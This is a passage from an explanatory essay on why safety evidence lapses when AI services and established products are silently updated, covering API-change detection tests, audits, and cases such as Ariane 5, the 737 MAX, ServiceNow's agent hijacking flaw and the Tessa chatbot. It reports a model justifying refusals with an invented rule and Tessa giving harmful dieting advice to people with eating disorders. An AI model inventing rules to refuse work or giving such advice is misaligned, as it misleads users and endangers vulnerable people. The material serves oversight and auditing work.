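*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports a similar audit of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 had public documents that fully connected a published safety evaluation to the system customers were using. The public documents also did not consistently explain clearly which changes lead a company to repeat its evaluation or narrow its earlier claims.

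It is unclear how far this confirms the scorecard. Abraham and Bucknall do not cite the ICML audit, but both papers are about silent updates and both describe the missing link as a "chain of custody". Both samples must also come from the fairly small group of companies that sell access to large models, so the two papers probably rely on largely the same public documents. Their agreement makes a clerical error less likely, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be.

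The ICML audit adds four small experiments on live services. One examined answers that steer a user away from a risky subject without refusing, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. The others compared different services that offer DeepSeek V3, different languages within one service, and one service's answers to questions repeated over 30 days at settings meant to remove randomness. Behaviour varied in all four experiments. Variation doesn't require an update, since a single unchanged deployment can treat a German-speaking customer and an English-speaking one differently.

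The ICML paper's experiments can't show whether a difference came from the weights, a filter or something else, because there is no public link between the service and a particular evaluated version. A forum post, *the name is not the model*, describes the same difficulty on a smaller scale. When accessed through one route, a model justified about one in ten refusals by citing a numbered rule that did not appear in its logged instructions, but it never did so through another route. The model might have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service might have supplied it, and a customer can't find out which.

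Contracts may also discourage outside audits. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting *benchmarking*, which means measuring a model on a standard set of tasks. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid it. The other five companies' terms don't mention benchmarking, but they have broader clauses against using the service to compete with the company, which could plausibly cover it. The count of six is cautious because it includes these five, and a company that never enforced its clause against researchers would have good reason to dispute being included.

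### What 143 changelog entries contain

Companies do announce many of their updates. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, classified 143 changelog entries from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, dated October 2023 to January 2025. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports that 61.1% of these updates could increase *systemic risk*, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, and that only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

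The first figure depends heavily on what the classifiers thought could raise risk. They included new features, greater capabilities and wider availability, and their examples of updates that deserve a full risk assessment include longer answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. An app launch can certainly increase the number of people a fault would reach. But on such a broad definition, almost any successful product raises systemic risk, and the figure says nothing about how often an update did harm. (Neither percentage works out exactly to a whole number of entries out of 143, so the classifiers presumably counted some entries in more than one category or left some out.)

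The 4.8% is also hard to interpret. A changelog lists only what a company chose to announce, and the scorecard found only two companies that mark safety-relevant changes in theirs. A company that adjusted its filters every week without announcing it would appear to do almost no safety work. The low share may therefore reflect reporting habits as much as actual safety work. The figure also covers a period that ended almost two years ago, and the companies have replaced their leading models several times since.

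The same study found that updated models scored better than the original releases, by an average of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. These figures make it unlikely that the typical announced update made a model worse overall. The tests are still needed, though, because Sheng and Lu's experiments showed that an average gain can hide many individual losses.

### How an outsider can detect a different model

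Customers can look for evidence of an unannounced model change in a service's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. The method tests whether a service's answers look like those of a genuine copy of the model.

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, which also puts the tokens in order from most to least likely. The test uses that order:

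1. The tester sends 100 ordinary questions to the service, each of them once.
2. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model and collects 100 answers to each question.
3. For every answer, the tester looks up where the genuine model ranked each token, takes the logarithms of those ranks and averages them. An answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score.
4. The tester finds the place of the service's answer among the 100 genuine ones. If 62 have lower scores and 4 have the same score, its place is r = (62 + 4U)/100, where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the tie.
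5. The tester repeats this for all 100 questions and checks whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere among the others. With another model, the values tend to bunch together. A standard statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

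Here n is the number of questions, and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of the values. The tester reports a difference if an honest service would produce an ω² at least this large less than 5% of the time.

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Zhu and colleagues replaced a varying share of a model's answers, from none to all, with those of an altered version, and averaged the test's power over that range. A jailbreak hidden in the system prompt was easy to detect, with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90. For models stored at 4-bit precision, average power was 0.39 to 0.64. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 0.05, the rate expected from false alarms alone, so a host could switch either model to 8-bit storage with hardly any risk that this test would reveal it.

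They also tried the test on commercial services. For a small Llama model, it reported a difference in 96% of trials at one provider and 99% at another, compared with 9% when they ran the same model on different hardware of their own. The services clearly differed in some way, but a different setting or an added instruction could have caused this, so the result doesn't prove that either provider substituted another model.

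### Honest variation and false alarms

Honest providers make many small choices that change a model's answers. They set its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks each token, and they may add repetition penalties or their own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), by Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to allow for these choices.

Like the rank-based test, this test requires a genuine copy of the model. It measures how improbable each answer is under that copy, compared with the copy's own answers, in standard deviations. It then finds the single temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall, since an honest provider's settings should shift all the answers together. Finally, it counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an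 alarm at more than 7 such answers out of 200. The researchers set this limit by running the genuine model under 18 configurations that an honest provider might use.

On 26 services that they took to be honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. They judged honesty from the providers' documents and a short technical check, so if a provider was secretly running something else and the test missed it, the miss could have been counted as a correct result. When they replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases.

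The three weak results are the most relevant for judging maturity because all three involve the previous release of the same model. The test detected Qwen3.6 among answers sold as Qwen3.8 only 33% of the time in one case and 42% in another. In the third case, which used long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The test is good at catching a cheap substitute from another company but much worse at distinguishing neighbouring versions, which is what a customer needs after an ordinary update. However, an update would replace all of the answers, and the experiments replaced at most a quarter.

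When the same study widened the rank-based test's limits enough to allow for honest variation, the test had no power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who assumed that the tester knows the provider's settings. But customers rarely know them, so they have to choose between missing some substitutions and accusing some honest providers.

It is sometimes debatable whether an alarm is false. One service openly added its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that added instructions can make tests of this kind wrongly indicate that an honest provider has substituted a model. Accusing the provider of fraud would then be unfair, but it would still be useful for the furniture shop to know that new instructions had been placed before its own, regardless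 of who added them or why.

### Comparing a service with its own past

Both of these tests need the model's weights, so they can't check models whose makers keep the weights secret, which include most of the best-known ones. A customer can instead record a service's answers today and compare them with its answers next week. This can't show whether the model was genuine to begin with, but a shop doesn't need to know that if it only wants to find out when its record stopped applying.

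In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) studied services that return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with an answer. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 *endpoints*, each a single model offered by a single company. They counted a lasting shift in the probabilities as a suspected change, and found 37 (about 0.86 per endpoint per year) at seven of the ten companies. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might have expected the most stability. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

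They found no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 years of combined observation across 19 endpoints. By the rule of three, OpenAI's true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes a year, half the overall average. One of those endpoints was a snapshot from August 2024 for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 different fingerprint codes. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests that many of the codes reflect infrastructure changes that hardly affect the answers.

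About three-quarters of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, don't return token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method that needs only the answers. It uses questions on which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so the service sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. They watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI confirmed one of them in its changelog, which reported that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

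Hourly checks by this method would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, so the furniture shop seems to have little reason not to run them. However, they would probably miss a new safety filter that reacts only to questions about wall fixings, because it would leave the answers to the test questions unchanged. If the checks detect no change, that is good evidence that the weights are the same, but only weak evidence that the filters are.

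### From a detected change to harm

A detected change can be harmless. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored the model Kimi K2 at several hosts. They saw no change at its developer's own endpoint, but nearly every check at the host DeepInfra raised an alarm. In December 2025, their monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, whose staff confirmed that a machine had failed and that they had moved to another hardware provider. The monitor had worked correctly, but its output could not show whether Parasail had changed the hardware or the model.

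The documentary audits measure harm even less directly. Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score reflects missing public evidence and doesn't show misconduct. A company could earn full marks for carefully announcing a model update that leads to dangerous advice, and a company that tests every change thoroughly could score poorly because it publishes nothing. To connect disclosure with harm, researchers would need to compare failures after announced and unannounced updates, and neither the scorecard nor the ICML audit collected such data.

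Good disclosure of earlier safety tests also can't guarantee that the next version is safe. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, also from ICML, uses a mathematical proof and experiments to argue that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably show whether it will still behave safely after an update. Somebody has to test the new version, which requires knowing that it exists. This is the practical case for disclosing updates, and for Abraham and Bucknall's proposal to tie new duties to measured changes in behaviour.

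When a monitor detects a change, the shop can start a new count of conversations from that date and run its 6,500 tests on refunds and bookcases, which measure harm much more directly than the letter "x" does. At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, testing would take about 23 working days a year. Without a monitor or a notice from the supplier, the shop would have to test on a fixed schedule. It could then spend weeks checking a model that hadn't changed, or miss a change made the day after the tests ended.

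## Established products that failed after something was added

A customer who detects a change still has to find out whether it caused harm, and companies that change a product deliberately often skip this step too. In several well-documented failures of established technology, the engineers knew what was new but still relied on a track record that no longer applied. The clearest examples come from rockets and aircraft, where official investigators or regulators established what went wrong. The AI cases are more recent, and the evidence about their causes is mostly weaker.

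### Old software on a new rocket

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket took off for the first time. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4. The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and its movements in space, and it failed in five steps:

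1. A function for aligning the unit before launch kept running after lift-off, when its results no longer meant anything.
2. One of its values depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 moved sideways much faster than Ariane 4, so this value grew much larger than anyone expected.
3. The software tried to store the value as a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. This caused an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any error.
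4. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, because the backup ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
5. The main computer mistook the failed unit's diagnostic data for flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected only four, because they thought the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables. A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

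The builders acted as if Littlewood and colleagues' c, which here is the confidence that the new flight would be no harder than the old ones, were close to 1. For horizontal speed, c should have been close to zero, and the builders could have learned this from their own flight plan.

Ariane 5 didn't need the function that failed. On Ariane 4, it let the launch team restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989, but Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence. The board presumed that the engineers kept the function because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. If the rocket had flown for about ten more seconds, the function would have switched itself off.

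The engineers' caution was reasonable, since any change to working software can introduce a fault. But the software had worked well only on Ariane 4's flights. The Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that this previous use had validated such critical equipment. It also rejected the programme's view that software should count as correct until shown to be faulty, and recommended the opposite assumption. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's response, promised to switch the function off after lift-off and to test the unit's electronics on simulated real trajectories.

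### A new control function in a familiar aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Fifty years later, it approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative, by amending the existing certificate. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make it unstable in some critical situations. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly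 during normal flight.

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing made faulty assumptions about how pilots unfamiliar with MCAS would deal with it. The committee found that pilots were uninformed about MCAS and that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light. One of Boeing's test pilots had called a ten-second test scenario "catastrophic". A 737 pilot's experience is good evidence that the pilot can handle situations that 737s have produced before, but poor evidence about a function that earlier passenger 737s did not have, particularly if nobody has told the pilot about it.

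The aircraft's familiarity also had commercial value. Boeing designed the MAX so that pilots would need only limited additional training, and MCAS, a powerful new control function, threatened that aim. The committee describes a plan to play down MCAS. A review board that gives established products a shorter review creates a similar incentive for suppliers to describe major changes as minor.

The report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, also blames production pressure, concealment and weak FAA oversight. Any of these could ruin a new aircraft too, so misplaced trust in an old design explains only part of what happened. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that the rules were defective if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

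The 737 family had made a very large number of flights, but Boeing had changed the design only a few times, so even a perfect record for earlier derivatives would have been weak evidence about the MAX. Suppose none of the eleven earlier derivatives had a fatal design flaw, and let p be the probability that a derivative has one. Solving (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05 gives a p of about 0.24, so we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in four derivatives has such a flaw.

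### An update that made a flight computer more fragile

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark began to descend without a command from the pilots. The descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it (Scramble, *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*). Airbus (2025) concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive, and the operators of some 6,000 aircraft had to arrange modifications over a weekend (Aviation Week, *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, 2025).

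Solar radiation was already a hazard before 2025. EASA attributes the problem to "a susceptibility introduced by a software update" in one of the onboard computers. This computer controls the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. AeroMorning reports that the same type of computer was not affected when running earlier versions of the software. In the worst case, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*, the elevators could move without a command and strain the aircraft beyond its structural limits.

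Software can make a computer more sensitive to radiation because it determines what happens after radiation flips a bit in memory, for example from 0 to 1. One program might check the value against a second copy before using it, while another might use it immediately. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, a contributor suggests that a condition in new software could in theory be more susceptible than anything in earlier versions. This explanation is plausible, but it is the contributor's conjecture, not an official finding.

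The same discussion links to a FlightGlobal report that the update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight. If so, a change intended to make the A320 safer created a regression that appeared only under rare conditions. Ariane 5, by contrast, exploded because engineers left an old function alone, so refusing all changes is no safer as a general policy than accepting them all.

The A320's longer history was still useful because earlier versions of the software did not have the weakness. FlightGlobal reported that EASA told operators to uninstall the new version, although the directive itself called for replacing or modifying the computer. A company that has kept an older version with a good record can go back to it, but the furniture shop can do this only until its supplier withdraws the old snapshot. Aviation also has investigators who examine incidents in which nobody dies,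 which is why a descent of a few seconds led to an emergency directive within 30 days.

### TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. They work close to the eyes, the brain and major arteries, and often can't see the tip of an instrument directly. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. The machine-learning software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

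In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared the reports the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after the addition. The yearly figures below assume three years before the addition and four years after.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of malfunctions or injuries | 8 (7 malfunctions, 1 injury) | at least 100 |
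| Reports per year | 2.7 | at least 25 |
| People reported injured | 1 | at least 10 |
| People reported injured per year | 0.3 | at least 2.5 |

In most of the reported injuries, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and in another case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both are suing in Texas, and one lawsuit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the software changes.

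The increase is unlikely to be due to chance. If reports had arrived at a constant rate over the seven years, about 46 of the 108 would be expected in the first three years, but there were eight. For the 11 injuries alone, a constant rate would give about a 2% chance of one or none in the first three years.

But these calculations only test whether the number of reports per year stayed the same. A hospital needs to know the risk per operation, and the number of operations is unknown. If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after 2021 as before, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. Ninefold growth would be large but not impossible for a product that started from nothing around 2018 and was then held back by the pandemic, when hospitals postponed many operations.

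The reports are also uncertain. The FDA warns that they often lack detail, that several can concern the same incident, and that nobody should use them alone to assign blame. People may also report more problems after a product attracts lawsuits. The FDA had received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's heart monitors, which also use AI, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal event. Medtronic has an interest in that conclusion, but a raw count of reports can exaggerate the number of failures.

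It is also unclear how TruDi's AI would have caused the injuries. Acclarent says the new software identifies anatomy and plans a path, but most of the alleged errors concerned the position of the instruments. If the software mislabelled a structure, a surgeon could misjudge how close an instrument was to an artery. But the instrument tracking, which TruDi had before the AI was added, could also have failed. According to the lawsuits, the same surgeon operated on both stroke patients, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the device than cases from two surgeons would be.

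One of the lawsuits claims that this surgeon, also a paid consultant to Acclarent, had warned the company about unresolved problems, and that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave the warning or verify the lawsuits' allegations, which Acclarent denies. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports indicate only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Integra sees "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

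So the TruDi figures don't prove that AI made the device more dangerous. To test that, researchers would need to know how many operations took place in each period, which software version the surgeon used and whether the AI features were switched on. Even without this information, a hospital would be wrong to keep relying on the good record from before 2021. The increase in reports could have come from the AI, wider use or better reporting, and in all three cases, eight reports in three years is a bad guide to what the hospital should expect now.

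American rules make it easy for a medical device to benefit from an older one's record. Reuters reports that most AI-enabled devices don't need tests on patients because their makers can cite previously authorised devices, including ones without AI. Alexander Everhart, an expert on medical device regulation, told Reuters that AI brings new uncertainty to this long-established practice. Recall data support his concern, since 43% of the AI device recalls in one study came less than a year after authorisation.

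### Old systems with new permissions

An addition can also increase risk by giving an old system access to more data or letting it do more. In the next three cases, all from 2026, an old weakness or an ordinary trick became more serious because of what the AI could access.

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to manage their computer systems and support requests. Its Virtual Agent chatbot handled tasks such as filing support tickets and resetting passwords. ServiceNow later connected it to AI agents that could carry out more kinds of tasks for users. According to the CVE Program's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the resulting flaw could let an outsider without a login impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. The record rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

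ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), a warning from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, attributes the vulnerability to combining the new agents with the old chatbot, which had weak authentication. This explanation probably overstates the old chatbot's role. The official record lists both the chatbot's interface and the new agent application as affected, and Knowles's *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (2026) reports that part of the weakness came with the new application.

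AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, argues that ordinary authentication weaknesses become more severe when they give access to an AI agent. AppOmni sells protection against such problems, but its argument seems right. An attacker who impersonates an administrator to an agent that creates accounts can gain lasting control, whereas impersonating an employee to a chatbot that files tickets is a nuisance. The case is evidence of a serious danger but not of actual harm, since ServiceNow repaired the systems it hosts in October 2025, before the flaw became public, and the US cybersecurity agency's January 2026 entry lists no known exploitation.

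Google's case is stranger because the old component did not change. An *API key* is a code that a program sends to an online service to identify itself. A website with a Google map includes such a key in its page code, where anyone can read it. For more than ten years, Google told developers that these keys were not secret. But Gemini, Google's AI model, accepts the same keys as permission to reach private data. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes how the firm Truffle Security scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 public keys, including some of Google's own, that now also worked for Gemini.

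ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access* (2026) explains that the keys gained this access automatically when somebody enabled Gemini's interface in the same project, and that users got no explicit warning. Suppose the furniture shop put a map of its showroom online in 2016. In 2026, one of its programmers enables Gemini in the same Google project for an experiment. The page with the map hasn't changed in ten years, but a visitor may now be able to use its key to read files the programmer uploaded or run up charges on the shop's account.

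Willison (2026) argues that the developer did not misconfigure anything, because the key was harmless when it was published and gained new privileges only afterwards. According to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI*, Google first dismissed Truffle Security's report but later acknowledged the problem and began to fix it. The count of 3,000 keys covers those open to misuse, whether or not anyone misused them. Even a thorough review of the map page alone would have missed all of them.

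On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer* (2026) summarises the company's initial report. In June, a wallet developer downloaded a tampered-with AI tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets. In September, another engineer downloaded malicious code during what seemed to be a job interview. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' computers. They used one of these for the theft nine days later. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea rejects the accusation.

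In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal regards the AI tool as the only new element in the hack. He lists the other steps, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and comments that "none of it required a model". Companies have spent years asking what attackers could do with AI, but Segal thinks few have asked what attackers could do with the companies' own AI tools.

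This corrects headlines about an AI heist, but it also limits what the case proves. If everything else was conventional, the attackers might have reached the two computers by conventional means too. It is hard to judge whether the theft would have failed without the tool when we don't know what the tool had permission to do. Narrower permissions would have made Binance safer in either case.

### New inputs, new authority and new reliance

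These failures happened in different ways, so different checks would have caught them.

| Case | What was mature | What was new | How the old record stopped applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The inertial reference system | The rocket and its trajectory | New inputs |
| A320 | The aircraft and its flight computer | A software version | Worse handling of corrupted inputs |
| 737 MAX | The aircraft family | MCAS | New authority, and new reliance on pilots |
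| ServiceNow | The support chatbot | AI agents | New authority |
| Google API keys | Public keys for maps and similar services | Access to Gemini | New authority |
| Binance | The company's internal systems | An internal AI tool | Probably new authority |
| TruDi | The navigation system | Machine-learning features | Possibly new reliance by surgeons |

New inputs are the easiest to check in advance. Ariane 5's engineers could have compared the range of values in the old flights with the range they expected in the new ones. The A320 only partly fits the new-input group, because the corrupted data were not new and the updated software apparently handled them worse. The natural check would be to test the old and new software on the same corrupted data.

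New authority mainly affects how severe failures are. Suppose the shop's chatbot gets 200 refund decisions wrong per million conversations. While it only gives information, each mistake costs about 40 euros, or 8,000 euros for all 200. If the shop then lets the chatbot pay refunds of up to 2,000 euros by itself, the same 200 mistakes could cost up to 400,000 euros. The failure rate hasn't changed, so even a perfectly accurate operating record would not show the increased risk. The shop could see it by reading the chatbot's list of permissions, which takes much less time than checking 6,500 answers.

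New reliance is the hardest to check because it depends on how people behave. A surgeon may look at the patient's scans less carefully once a screen shows a recommended path. Whether this happened with TruDi is unknown. Detecting it would require watching surgeons work with and without the new feature, since a laboratory test measures only the software's accuracy. With the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on pilots to correct a malfunction they had never heard of. A test with ordinary pilots who didn't know what to expect would have been more informative than one with Boeing's own staff.

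When the vendor of Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, added generative AI, the chatbot became able to give answers that nobody had written or approved in advance.

### The additions that went well

All seven cases became known because something went wrong or a researcher found a serious flaw. They therefore show how an addition can undermine a good record, but they are almost no help in estimating how often that happens. If companies added AI to 1,000 established products and 20 became more dangerous, journalists might write about five of the 20. A reader who knew only those five stories couldn't tell whether 2% or 50% of the products had become more dangerous.

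Successful additions rarely attract an investigation. Airbus and Boeing have changed their aircraft many times without causing a disaster, and few people outside the companies could name one of those changes. Medtronic says the AI in its heart monitors greatly reduced false alerts while keeping the true ones, but this is the manufacturer's own claim. The Swedish mammography trial gave much better evidence that adding AI to an established practice can improve it.

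Bad additions can also go unnoticed. If a navigation system slightly increased the risk of a complication that surgeons already expected occasionally, each surgeon might see only one or two extra cases and blame bad luck. A fault like the A320's would be much harder to notice in a chatbot, which has no flight recorder and no independent investigators. So the number of reported failures could be higher or lower than the real number, depending on which additions people look at.

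A list of every product that received an addition would be a better starting point than a collection of failures. The FDA has something close to this for medical devices, a list of 1,357 that use AI, though it warns that the list is incomplete. Reuters matched at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 to devices on the list. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. To calculate how often the devices fail, researchers would still need to know how many patients doctors treated with each version of each device.

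## Products whose underlying model was changed

The chatbot Tessa had stronger evidence behind it than most chatbots when its vendor changed it. Researchers had tested it in a randomized trial and read thousands of its conversations. The vendor then added a component that could write its own answers, and neither the trial nor the transcripts included any such answers.

### Tessa before the change

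Psychologists at several American universities built Tessa, a chatbot to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. Tessa led at-risk women aged 18 to 30 through eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and images in the media. It ran on the platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. Tessa was *rule-based*, meaning it chose its replies from a set people had written in advance.

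Prewritten replies can also do damage. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report that the developers read comments from 2,409 users of the chatbot Tessa. When Tessa asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. The developers rewrote replies like this one. In 26,305 lines of comments received after 10 March 2020, they found several errors, all minor. By the rule of three, the rate of serious errors would be below about 1.1 in 10,000 comments, if the comments were independent and the reviewers recognised every serious error.

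Reading the transcripts took the team at most 60 hours over six months. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing these reviews even after a chatbot is finished, because a later change could introduce new problems. This happened in January 2020, when they added a reminder for some users and the unsubscribe function stopped working properly.

The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. In the table, *d* is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, and a value around 0.2 usually counts as small.

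| Outcome, compared with the waiting list | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns about weight and shape | Larger reduction (d = −0.20) | Larger reduction (d = −0.19) |
| Acceptance of thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall symptoms of eating disorders | Larger reduction (d = −0.29) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
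| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

The last row shows the most impressive result, but the 95% confidence interval at six months runs from 1.26 to 3.59, so the true benefit could be modest. C. Barr Taylor, one of the developers, told MDedge that the chatbot had worked better than expected.

These are good results for a cheap program, but they have limits. The trial compared Tessa with waiting, so it can't show that Tessa was as good as a human counsellor. It measured symptoms and diagnoses, and its summary gives no rate of harmful replies. It also tested a prevention program, whereas anyone could use a chatbot on a charity's website, including people who already had an eating disorder.

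### The upgrade and the dieting advice

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass changed the chatbot later in 2022 in what Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". The upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that Cass made this change to all its products.

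NEDA was also preparing to close its telephone helpline after more than 20 years. In March 2023, its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the helpline's volunteers that the charity would move towards AI and offer people Tessa. Thompson later denied that the chatbot was a replacement, but The Register's *Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice* (2023) cites a recording in which the chair of NEDA's board told staff about a transition to Tessa around 1 June. If people who would have called the helpline turned to Tessa instead, Tessa's users changed as well as its technology.

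In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had developed an eating disorder in childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon recommended losing weight, counting calories and eating less than the body uses. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Maxwell published the conversation. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports Maxwell's account that NEDA officials first called her claims a lie, then deleted their post after seeing screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar answers from Tessa. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots.

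NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA consented to the changes. Thompson told Michigan Public that Cass never advised NEDA of them and that NEDA "did not and would not have approved them". Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the change. Both statements could be true, because a contract can allow a vendor to improve its software without notifying the customer each time. If this contract did, NEDA had agreed to future changes without knowing what they would be.

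They also disagree about the earlier warnings. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorder charity, reported that Tessa had advised replacing "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. The language was quickly removed. Rauws says it came from the prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denies that the team wrote it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines and NEDA reported it, but Thompson doesn't know which incident Rauws means. A shared log of which component produced each answer would probably have settled both disputes.

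Tessa's developers had reason to doubt that a generative version would be as safe. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that they used prewritten replies because AI wasn't ready for this population. Chan and colleagues had suggested an AI-driven version as a next step if the first one proved effective. But the first version's effectiveness was only a reason to develop a second, which still needed its own testing.

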